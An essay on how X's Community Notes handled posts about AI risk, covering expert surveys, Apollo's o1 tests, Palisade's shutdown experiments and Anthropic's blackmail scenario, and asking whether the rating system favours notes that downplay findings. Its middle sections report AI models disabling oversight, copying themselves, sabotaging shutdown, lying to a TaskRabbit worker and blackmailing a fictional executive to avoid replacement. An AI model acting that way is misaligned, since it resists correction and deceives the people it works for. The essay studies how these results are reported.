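Posts about expert opinion are harder to correct, because one survey can support several accurate headlines. In an April 2023 note, a contributor objected that a post had misrepresented AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. That figure is right, but researchers who answered the survey's question about losing control of AI gave a median of 10%. If the post used that answer, it was also accurate, and the note was wrong to say it misrepresented the survey.

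One rating of this note survives. The rater found it helpful and ticked the boxes for good sources and important context, but not the one for addressing the post's claim.

In an October 2023 note, a contributor cited surveys and the Statement on AI Risk to support the claim that "a significant amount of researchers" share concerns about existential risk, as do the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The claim is accurate, but without a precise figure, a reader could take "significant" to mean a tenth of researchers or most of them.

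The October note had Needs More Ratings status in the archive's snapshot, probably because so few people had rated it. Six had by then, and 11 had by the end of the list. With the overall mean of 0.3 used in earlier examples, Laprevotte's approximation gives a note a score of about 0.385 after 11 unanimous "helpful" ratings from neutral raters. It would need a twelfth to reach 0.40. Most of the other notes in the sample have fewer than 12 known ratings, so where they failed to gain Helpful status, the failure might be weak evidence of what raters thought of them.

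Raters were split on a May 2024 note that answered a claim that the scientists who worry about AI causing extinction are an "infinitesimal minority". The note's writer replied that the three most cited AI scientists are all worried and that most AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more.

The writer was right on the main point, since nearly half of those asked in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the risk at 10% or more. The details were less precise, as the survey's figures cover other terrible outcomes as well as extinction. The writer also linked to a Google Scholar search and the Statement on AI Risk for the three scientists, so raters had to match the names themselves.

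Five individual ratings survive, two of them favourable. Both supporters ticked the same boxes, including "good sources" and "unbiased language". Two opponents marked the sources as missing or unreliable. One of them also called the note argumentative or biased, and the other called it opinion or speculation. The note had three links, so these two raters either distrusted the sources or ticked whatever boxes would help to reject the note.

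The last opponent's only stated reason was that the post needed no note. This person may have fully accepted the correction and still considered "infinitesimal minority" an acceptable exaggeration in an argument. X's formula counts that rating as "not helpful", just as it would a rating from someone who thinks the note is false.

In September 2024, two contributors argued about extinction from AI. One said in a note that AI scientists had "written at length" about how AI could cause it, and linked to essays by Yoshua Bengio and others. That claim is easy to verify. The contributor also said that a large enough neural network can implement "any possible algorithm", citing the universal approximation theorem.

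The theorem is narrower than that. Its standard form shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a limited range of inputs. It doesn't cover every algorithm or show that training would find the right network. The two raters known to have approved the note don't seem to have minded the difference, and both ticked "good sources". A third rater rejected the note as opinion or speculation but didn't mark anything in it as incorrect.

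About three hours after that note, another contributor filed an NNN note, perhaps on the same post. The writer argued that the post was a personal opinion and that many, "if not all", routes to extinction assume an AI that can "perfectly predict everything", which the writer called "pure speculation and sci-fi". The writer ticked the box for trustworthy sources but included no link.

Some arguments that AI could cause extinction may depend on an implausibly capable AI, but such arguments do not usually assume that it can predict perfectly. None of the main disagreements in the 2023 adversarial collaboration depended on that assumption. Seventeen people rated the NNN note, more than rated any other note in the sample except those on the drone story. Its author had filed it as "not misleading", so X could not have displayed it to readers, however those seventeen people rated it.

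More people might rate such notes today. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered only in September 2026 that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction.

### OpenAI's o1 and the words "at all costs"

Six of the notes concern one set of tests. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, tested whether OpenAI's o1 model would disable the software overseeing it or try to copy itself elsewhere to avoid replacement. The results depended heavily on the instructions given to the model.

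| Instruction to o1 | Tried to disable oversight | Tried to copy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue your goal at all costs | 5% | 2% |
| Here is your goal | Under 1% | Never |

The first version of Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* gave the 5% and 2% figures but left out the instruction. Its author, Shakeel Hashim, added the missing context on 6 December and apologised. His post about the article received a note on or before that day.

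That note said o1 "acted this way" after being told to pursue a goal no matter what, and that the behaviour "didn't happen spontaneously". It called the result a valid example of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves. It also linked to Apollo's paper and Hashim's admission. Of the nine surviving ratings, eight are "helpful" and one is "somewhat helpful".

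Three days later, another contributor wrote a rival note that began "The above CN [Community Note] is wrong" and objected that the model had "acted this way even when not told to pursue at any cost". A third contributor, writing in January 2025 about a different post, sided with the first. This contributor wrote that the model behaved this way only when the testers gave the "at all costs" instruction, and that without it the model "never attempted to copy itself".

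The last two notes seem to contradict each other, but each was right about one behaviour and left out the other. Without the instruction, o1 sometimes tried to disable oversight, which supports the rival note, but it never attempted copying, which supports the January note. All three writers referred to the model's behaviour only as "this" or "this way", so a reader could not tell which behaviour they meant.

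The first note has the same gap. The instruction explains most of what Apollo saw, since the rate of disabling oversight was at least five times as high with it. But "didn't happen spontaneously" is too strong, because the behaviour also occurred, though rarely, without the instruction.

One note could have covered both behaviours: "Told to pursue its goal at all costs, o1 tried to disable oversight in 5% of tests and to copy itself in 2%. Without that instruction, the rates were under 1% and zero." That takes about 170 of the 280 characters. The "zero" would describe only these tests. If a model tried to copy itself once in every 200 runs on average, a test of 200 runs would still record no attempts about 37% of the time. Gemini 1.5, which Apollo also tested, tried to copy itself without the instruction, so the January writer's "never" applies to o1 but not to AI models in general.

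Readers could have seen at most one side of this dispute, because the rival writer was defending a post and filed the note as "not misleading". The archive shows no status for any of the three notes.

### Accurate quotations and missing halves

The writer of another o1 note said that a post overstated the findings, and quoted Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, calling the scenario "quite toy-ish compared to the real situation". The writer also quoted him saying that the tests took place in a secure environment, without access to the model's real weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Seven people rated the note.

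The note is fair as a reply to an exaggerated post. In a longer thread on the subject, Hobbhahn complained that some people had drastically overclaimed what the tests showed and that others had reacted by dismissing the results. Hobbhahn explained that Apollo did not consider the scenarios realistic or think current models could cause a catastrophe this way. The tests still weakened one argument for safety, that models are not yet capable of scheming, and Hobbhahn thought people should be "slightly more concerned".

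A reader of the note would learn that Hobbhahn, who was in charge of the tests, thought a post had gone too far, but would probably not guess that Hobbhahn also saw the results as a reason for more concern. One note had room for both "toy-ish" and "slightly more concerned." Raters would have had to look up what Hobbhahn had written elsewhere to notice the omission, because nothing in the note was wrong.

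The real note closest to Note C's claim that the laboratory "told the model to do it" is from 8 December 2024. Its writer said that the researchers had told o1 to continue its goal at any cost, "which includes saving itself", and that the model was "just acting on the instructions and does not have any feeling of survival".

This note makes three claims. The first, about the instruction, is correct for most of the tests. The second is an interpretation, since Apollo didn't tell the model to evade oversight or copy itself, and people disagree about whether "at all costs" covers those actions. An employee given the same instruction by a manager would not normally take it as permission to disable a security system. The third claim may be true, but the experiment didn't measure feelings. The one surviving rating is "helpful", with ticks for good sources and unbiased language. The cited source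 supports the first claim, and a rater who checked only that claim could easily have approved the other two as well.

Some notes were true but would have applied to almost any AI experiment. One from January 2025 said that the o1 behaviour "occurred in a controlled research environment" and described the purpose of Apollo's study. It omitted the one detail that would have helped readers judge the result, which was the instruction. Three of the four known raters found the note helpful. One of those three had also approved the first o1 note a month earlier, ticking the same five boxes. The fourth rater thought the note missed key points and was unnecessary.

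Another general note pointed out that users can steer ChatGPT with prompts, so screenshots of its answers "don't prove AI independence". This is sound advice. The one known rater marked the note unhelpful, biased and missing key points. That might be harsh, but it gives no evidence of what this particular user had typed.

A more specific correction concerned an older experiment. In 2023, testers reported that GPT-4 had pretended to have poor eyesight and so persuaded a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a test designed to block bots. A note from October 2024, which only three people rated, said that the model could not use web pages on its own and that researchers had to prompt it to use TaskRabbit. Both points make the model look less independent, but they don't address the lie, which for many people was the disturbing part of the story.

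Publishing all of Apollo's logs would correct several of these notes, but it would not end the argument over the instruction to "achieve your goal at all costs". Hashim considers this a very normal thing to type and thinks it almost guaranteed that some user will give a model a similar order. Apollo says the tests measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Others suspect that o1 was playing the part of an evil AI from its training text. Apollo answers that a model in that role could still do real harm.

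### One line in a shutdown test

The same search found no archived notes on two better-known experiments that made headlines in May 2025. The latest known rating in the sample is from 29 January 2025, so the absence is probably due to the archive's coverage, not a lack of interest among contributors. Both experiments still show what a note writer would have had to fit into 280 characters.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems. After three problems, the models were told that requesting another would shut down the computer. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when the instructions asked it to allow shutdown, and in 79 of 100 when they didn't.

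A writer could accurately say that o3 disobeyed an explicit request in 7 runs, that it complied in 93, or that it resisted in 79 when nobody had asked it to comply. The first and third sound alarming, and the second sounds reassuring. An extra instruction made the bad behaviour rarer in o3, whereas in o1's case an extra instruction made it more common. "The laboratory told the model to do it" would be wrong here, because Palisade had told o3 only to solve the problems.

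People have interpreted the result very differently. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2025) that some OpenAI models "really don't want to be shutdown". Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* quotes Representative Scott Perry telling a House hearing that "the AI has chosen on occasion to further its goals" over those of the people who wrote the code. "On occasion" fits a rate of 7 runs in 100 better than 79 in 100. "Its goals" is more debatable, since o3 was trying to solve maths problems that its testers had given it.

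In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) is sceptical of a later version of the study, which covered 13 models. In it, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. A request to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the request took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but objects to treating this as evidence that a model would resist while causing a catastrophe. The evidence comes from a single task that involved no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained after the request came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found that three leading models stopped resisting when the researchers explained either why the shutdown was necessary or how to shut down, which the models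 could do just by asking for the next problem.

These are good reasons not to generalise from Palisade's percentages, but they are less reassuring about situations where nobody has thought to write the extra line. The three models that resisted most were also the most capable of the 13, so counting the other ten as evidence against the worry, as Thorstad suggests one might, could understate it.

A note could also have gone out of date. In the May 2025 test, xAI's Grok models allowed every shutdown when instructed to, so a contributor could have written that only OpenAI's models disobeyed. Grok 4 later disobeyed more often than any other model tested.

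### Blackmail, as people read it in 2025 and 2026

In Anthropic's test, its model Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company. The model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 "often resorts to blackmail" when facing replacement, and said the scenario was fictional. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* put the rate at 84%, even when the replacement had similar values. A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported further tests on 16 models from several companies. Its figures for Claude Opus 4 varied with the test conditions.

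| Conditions | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| A goal that clashed with the company's plans, and a threat of replacement | 96% |
| A threat of replacement only | 86% |
| Both, plus an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| Neither | 0% |

As with the survey of AI researchers, a post and a "correction" could use different figures and both be accurate. A contributor who wanted to calm readers could have cited the 0%, or pointed out that Anthropic repeatedly revised the scenario to make bad behaviour more likely, while one who wanted to worry them could have cited the 37% of runs in which the model disobeyed a direct instruction.

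Anthropic disclosed that it had designed the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the model's only way to protect its goal. A note saying that the model "had no other option" would have overstated this, because the model could have accepted its replacement. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use. It could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a wish to survive, how much from bad reasoning about the company's interests and how much from suspicion of the set-up.

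By 2026, researchers had several explanations for earlier blackmail results. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Google DeepMind traced the results largely to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, which businesses almost never use, the risk of scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. Hashim's prediction about o1 could still be right, because a prompt that is very rare among businesses could turn up among more than a billion users.

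DeepMind's explanation doesn't fit all of Anthropic's results, because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of the runs where Anthropic gave it no goal. The two companies may have tested different models, or Anthropic's scenario may have contained other cues that pushed the model towards blackmail. Either way, writing in a note that a model blackmails people "only" when a prompt stresses its goal would repeat the mistake contributors made about o1.

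Kahn also reports a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which seven models sometimes lied or sabotaged systems to protect another AI model from shutdown, although the prompts did not stress any goal. Protecting another model is different from resisting one's own shutdown, so the study doesn't refute DeepMind. One result supports DeepMind, since Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in only 1% of trials when it was alone, compared with 31% when another model was present. Dawn Song, who led the study, told Kahn that the team did not know why.

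Anthropic later said the model had picked up blackmail from stories about evil AI in its training text, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That would explain where the behaviour came from, but it would not make it harmless. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report substantial progress in reducing blackmail in the original tests. They also describe new failures, including covert sabotage, which they call early warning signs. They urge caution about the rates because they deliberately searched for scenarios in which models misbehave.

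People still disagree about what such scenarios prove. In July 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* reported a simulation in which Claude disobeyed a fictional chief executive and helped an employee expose a safety problem. The article raised doubts about what a deliberately constructed scenario can show, but the lead researcher argued that the simulation exposed serious gaps in control.

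A contributor writing in May 2025 did not have this later work, and X would have locked the note's status long before that work appeared. A careful contributor could have said only that the model had blackmailed a fictional executive in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, and that nobody yet knew why.

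## Does the system favour notes that play findings down?

Some of the archived notes on o1 gave readers a milder picture of the tests than Apollo's own researchers had given. A handful of notes can't establish a tendency, but there is a plausible argument that Community Notes has one. A deflationary note makes a finding seem less significant than the post suggests, whether or not that is fair. An alarmist note makes a finding seem more dangerous than the evidence supports. The argument that X will favour deflationary notes has five steps:

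1. Raters prefer short, calm notes with sources.
2. Widely shared posts about AI experiments exaggerate findings more often than they minimise them.
3. "It was only a test" offends neither political side.
4. The reply to an overconfident dismissal is longer and more conditional.
5. Published notes therefore lean deflationary, even when the evidence does not.

Researchers have tested pieces of this argument, though mostly on subjects other than AI.

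### Sources matter more than brevity

Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, analysed 41,128 notes and 2.8 million ratings from October 2022 to June 2023. They estimated how each feature of a note changed the odds of a "helpful" rating, allowing for other features of the note and the post. The table applies their estimates to a note that half of its raters would otherwise find helpful.

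| Feature of the note | Share of raters who would find it helpful |
|---|---|
| Has a link, compared with no link | 73% |
| Links to a professional fact-check | 58% |
| Links to a social media post | 58% |
| Links to a public authority | 55% |
| Links to a news outlet | 54% |
| Links to scientific literature | 47% |
| Longer than average (by one standard deviation) | 51% |
| More complex than average (by one standard deviation) | 49% |

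Having a link matters far more than any other factor here. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a smaller estimate from the journal version of the study, which would make the first figure 70%. The part about sources is therefore well supported. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports links to professional fact-checks in about 7% of published notes but only 1% of notes rated Not Helpful.

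The system does not favour short notes, or at least no longer does. Longer notes did slightly better, within X's 280-character limit. In Li and Bakker's trial, the AI notes averaged 35.8 words and the human notes 26.9, and raters of every political leaning preferred the AI notes. The AI notes also had more links, so raters may not have preferred them for their length, but the extra length evidently didn't put them off.

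It is harder to establish whether raters prefer calm notes. A more positive tone raised the odds of a "helpful" rating by only 1.8%. Andreou and Sirivianos compared the vocabulary of published notes that divided raters very little with that of notes that divided them a lot. The words most typical of the unifying notes were "scam", "ethereum", "giveaway" and "airdrop", which reflect what a note is about rather than how it is written. Andreou and Sirivianos did not test wording or tone.

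The preference for certain sources could favour one side of a dispute over an AI experiment. A contributor can support "it was only a test" with a news article or a researcher's post. A contributor who wants to show that this dismissal goes too far may have to link to the paper, and notes that cite scientific literature do worse. This is only an association, though, and many of those notes may have concerned divisive subjects such as COVID, where any note does poorly.

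### Persuasion in notes and professional fact-checks

If raters rewarded manipulative wording, notes that dismiss a finding with a slogan might do well. Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva used their software to compare notes with two professional collections, one of 8,522 articles debunking pro-Kremlin disinformation and one of 681,346 fact-checks from organisations around the world. On average, notes did not contain more persuasion techniques than either collection.

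That comparison favours the notes because the researchers counted manipulative techniques per text. The software processed up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article, while a note has room for perhaps 50 words. A note could therefore use more techniques per sentence than an article and still contain fewer overall.

However, a few techniques were more common in notes than in the worldwide collection. One was the "conversation killer", a phrase that discourages further thought about a subject. "It was only a test" can be one. Raters gave notes with conversation killers slightly lower ratings, which is weak evidence against the idea that such phrases persuade them.

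The study also had a category called "exaggeration-minimisation". Notes in it were rated higher than other notes 6.1 percentage points more often than they were rated lower. The category combines making too much of something with making too little of it, so we can't tell from this result which one raters reward.

Other results do not suggest that raters prefer reassuring notes. Appeals to fear made almost no difference to ratings, and notes with emotionally loaded language were rated slightly higher. Notes flagged for "consequential oversimplification" had the largest advantage, 25.5 points. The term usually means a slippery-slope argument, in which one event leads to a chain of bad consequences. Alarmist notes are more likely than deflationary ones to use this kind of argument. But the software may also have flagged notes warning that a link would empty the reader's account. Raters like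 scam warnings for other reasons, so the figure is weak evidence that they would rate a slippery-slope argument about AI highly.

### How posts distort findings

In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired each of 800 findings from papers in medicine, biology, psychology and computer science with a news report or tweet about it. People with a degree in a relevant field then compared the two versions.

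| Change from paper to report | Tweets | News | Computer science, tweets and news together |
|---|---|---|---|
| More general | 67.4% | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| Less general | 16.5% | 28.5% | 30.4% |
| More certain | 32.9% | 33.0% | 43.5% |
| Clearly more sensational | 50.6% | 39.6% | 39.9% |

Tweets broadened findings about four times as often as they narrowed them. The imbalance was much smaller in computer science, although those figures include news reports as well as tweets. In the reports, 15% of the findings stated with certainty in the papers became uncertain, and 13% of the uncertain ones became certain.

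These percentages are probably too high for ordinary posts, because the researchers left out reports that were almost identical to the paper. The people comparing the versions also often disagreed. The researchers did not select any tweets for being widely shared, and they did not separate AI safety from the rest of computer science.

For AI safety itself, the best support is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and sometimes prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming often makes similar mistakes and that the press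 then reports it in lurid terms, frequently with references to science fiction. They give examples but did not count how often this happens.

Their critique also shows that exaggeration can begin in the research itself. One study of whether AI models cheat at chess defined hacking the game to include simply making an unexpected move. Someone who accurately repeated the result in a post could still mislead readers, and a contributor who checked the post against the paper would find nothing wrong.

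So posts about AI experiments probably exaggerate more often than they minimise, but how much more often is unknown. Any such imbalance weakens the argument's conclusion. Of the tweets that changed how general a finding was, 80% broadened it. If contributors and raters treated both kinds of error alike, about 80% of the resulting notes would correctly play the finding down. The same calculation for computer science gives 59%. Researchers can't tell from a count of published notes whether the system is biased unless they also know which way the posts erred.

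### Party and reassurance

So far, raters do not seem to split much by party over AI, which fits the claim that "it was only a test" offends neither side. But opinions on AI are diverging, so a note defending an AI company's product may become controversial.

A bigger problem is that warnings can be just as inoffensive. Neither party has a reason to object to "The model disobeyed an instruction in 7 of 100 runs", for example. This step would favour notes that play findings down only if raters found reassuring notes less partisan than warnings, and no study has compared the two.

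When raters disagree about AI for reasons other than party, X's single axis favours the more common opinion. If X's raters are as concerned about AI as most Americans, this would favour notes that warn about AI risk, but nobody has asked the raters their views on AI.

### Why a careful reply may do worse

A reply to a dismissal can be short. Suppose a post about the simulated-office experiment claims that the laboratory told the model to switch off its monitor, when the instructions only described a task. A contributor could answer in 125 characters: "The laboratory asked the model to finish a task and did not mention the monitor. The model switched it off in 37 of 100 runs." Space is even less of a problem on Meta's platforms, where notes can have up to 500 characters, according to *Facebook Community Notes*.

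A reply has to be hedged when the post dismisses what the experiment means. If someone writes that the result shows nothing about ordinary use, an honest reply is that the result might or might not carry over to it. A contributor can say this briefly, but only by admitting that the question is unresolved.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how people respond to cautious wording. They showed 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees. Each person saw some findings as general statements ("statins reduce the risk"), some in the past tense ("statins reduced the risk") and some hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each finding applied and how credible it was. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek the same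 questions and included their answers in the main comparison of wordings.

Participants rated hedged statements 0.14 points less credible than general ones, and past-tense statements 0.05 points more credible. They thought both kinds applied less widely than general statements. These differences are small but can matter near the threshold for publication. If a hedge lowered ratings on X by the same fraction of the scale, a note that would have scored 0.42 would score about 0.385 and stay hidden, while one that would have scored 0.45 would still be published.

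Some hedges seem to put readers off more than others. When the researchers asked which wording would best report a finding, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the general statement. Many complained that "might" was too vague to be informative. Contributors can apply this by describing what happened in the past tense, naming the study, and avoiding "might" where possible. This works equally well for notes that reassure and notes that warn.

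The list of reasons raters can choose from may further disadvantage notes that say "might". In the version that De and colleagues reproduce, raters can reject a note as "opinion or speculation". A warning about what AI could do later is speculative almost by definition, whereas a note saying that something happened in a test describes a past event. The list has no option for a note that overstates or understates a finding, so a rater who notices either problem must choose a less exact reason, such as "misses key points".

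Laypeople also read general statements more broadly than specialists did. On the same five-point scale, psychologists rated how widely these statements applied 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated it 0.48 points lower. If the same is true of AI, a researcher who posts that "AI models resist shutdown" may mean a few models on one task, while many readers think of AI in general. A note listing the models and the task would then help those readers, even though the researcher had not meant to exaggerate. But readers could take "AI models only follow instructions" just as broadly.

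A careful reply also takes more effort to check, and raters tend to avoid such work. Wack and colleagues cite research in which laypeople prioritised removing implausible falsehoods over plausible ones. The claim that an AI has declared war on its makers is implausible, while the claim that the model just did as it was told sounds reasonable even when it is false. If raters choose notes in the same way, they will notice crude exaggerations and miss tidy dismissals. This seems to me the most convincing part of the case that the system favours notes that play findings down, but the research behind it did not involve AI experiments.

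AI note writers could add to the problem. ChatGPT-5 preferred the bare general statement in 52% of its answers, while people preferred it in 6% of theirs, and both chatbots in the study found general statements more credible than laypeople did. The study did not include Grok, which writes most of X's AI notes. If Grok has the same preference, its notes will sound more certain than they should, whichever side they take. Some AI writers also tend to deny that events happened when they lack evidence, which would push notes towards playing findings down.

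### Four objections and a rule about misleading posts

Notes that play findings down are often correct. The note on GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker was right that researchers had helped the model. Summerfield and colleagues add that the prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a researcher hinted that the model should lie. A note containing both facts would make the finding seem less significant and leave readers better informed. Summerfield and colleagues still take the risk of scheming seriously. They conclude that the research does not justify strong claims "either way", so a note asserting that models can't scheme would also go beyond the evidence.

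Posts that dismiss AI risk, such as the one about an "infinitesimal minority" of worried scientists, also get notes. The archive has too few notes to show whether these posts get a proportionate share.

The same preferences could also help an alarmist note. "OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs" is short, specific and easy to source, but it leaves out how much lower the rate was when the instructions asked the model to allow shutdown. Raters who like confident, past-tense notes with a link would have little reason to object.

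Finally, most notes never appear, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share reaching Helpful status had been falling since May 2024. Most readers therefore see the original post alone. Suppose 80 of 100 misleading posts exaggerate and 20 minimise, and X publishes notes on 25% of the posts that exaggerate but only 15% of the posts that minimise. Twenty of the 23 published notes would play claims down. But 60 of the 77 posts without notes would be exaggerations, so readers would still see far more uncorrected alarm than reassurance.

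This weakens the claim that the system makes readers complacent overall, but it doesn't remove the unfairness. In the example, a false dismissal has an 85% chance of escaping correction, compared with 75% for an exaggeration. People may also give a published note more weight than a post because they know raters have approved it.

X's display rule is a better-documented reason to expect the system to favour notes that play findings down, and it doesn't depend on raters' taste. X shows only notes that call a post misleading, so an accurate report of an alarming result can be shown with a note that plays it down but not with one that confirms it. Likewise, a reassuring post can be shown only with a more worrying note. But if most posts about AI experiments are alarming, the rule will mostly hide notes that defend alarming findings.

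### A test with matched notes

Researchers could test whether raters favour notes that play findings down by showing them pairs of equally accurate notes, one playing a finding down and the other playing it up. Goyal and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for a note's quality, so a panel of specialists, half of them worried about AI risk and half sceptical, would need to judge accuracy. The specialists would grade each note without knowing how raters had responded, and the researchers would keep only pairs that both halves of the panel considered equally accurate.

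The shutdown experiment could supply a pair of notes. One would report the 93 runs in which o3 allowed shutdown when asked to, and the other would report the 7 in which it didn't. Both would be accurate and have the same link and nearly the same wording, but they would leave different impressions. In other pairs, one note could overstate a result as much as the other understates it.

Each note would also need a suitable post. A reassuring note makes sense under a post that exaggerates a finding, and a worrying note under one that dismisses it, so the posts would have to be equally wrong in opposite directions. Otherwise, raters might reject a note simply because the post didn't need it. The researchers should also write each note in a confident and a hedged version. If raters preferred the confident version of both reassuring and worrying notes, they would be rewarding confidence rather than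 reassurance.

The raters should be real contributors, split evenly between left and right and between people who are worried about AI and people who aren't. X's public data don't include opinions on AI, so the researchers would have to recruit contributors and ask them, preferably after the rating so that the question didn't influence their ratings. Contributors would first rate some ordinary notes so that the researchers could estimate their viewpoint factors and apply X's formula. Each person would see only one note from a pair, because seeing both would reveal the study's purpose.

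Suppose X's formula would publish 15% of the notes leaning one way and 25% of those leaning the other. These rates are realistic, since X publishes about 22% of notes on AI and technology. The test would need about 250 notes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gap half as large would take about 1,000 notes per group. These figures assume that each note's outcome is independent, but notes on the same experiment may succeed or fail together, so the researchers should use many experiments and account for this correlation in their analysis.

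They would also need enough ratings for each note. When Li and Bakker kept only the people who had rated every note on a post, each note had about eight ratings, and barely 2% of the notes reached Helpful status. With so few successes, a difference in publication rates would be very hard to detect. Fifty ratings for each of 500 notes would mean 25,000 ratings. At 36 seconds each, that is about 250 hours, or 12 minutes for each of 1,250 contributors, plus time for ordinary notes and questions.

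If notes that play findings down did better among both worried and unworried contributors, that would be good evidence of a shared preference for reassurance. If they did better only among unworried contributors, the outcome on X would depend on how many such people rate notes about AI. Equal publication rates would suggest that any lean among real notes comes from the posts, from what contributors choose to write or from X's rule against displaying confirmations. Researchers could measure the effect of that rule by collecting accurate posts about AI experiments and counting how many carry a note that plays the finding down.
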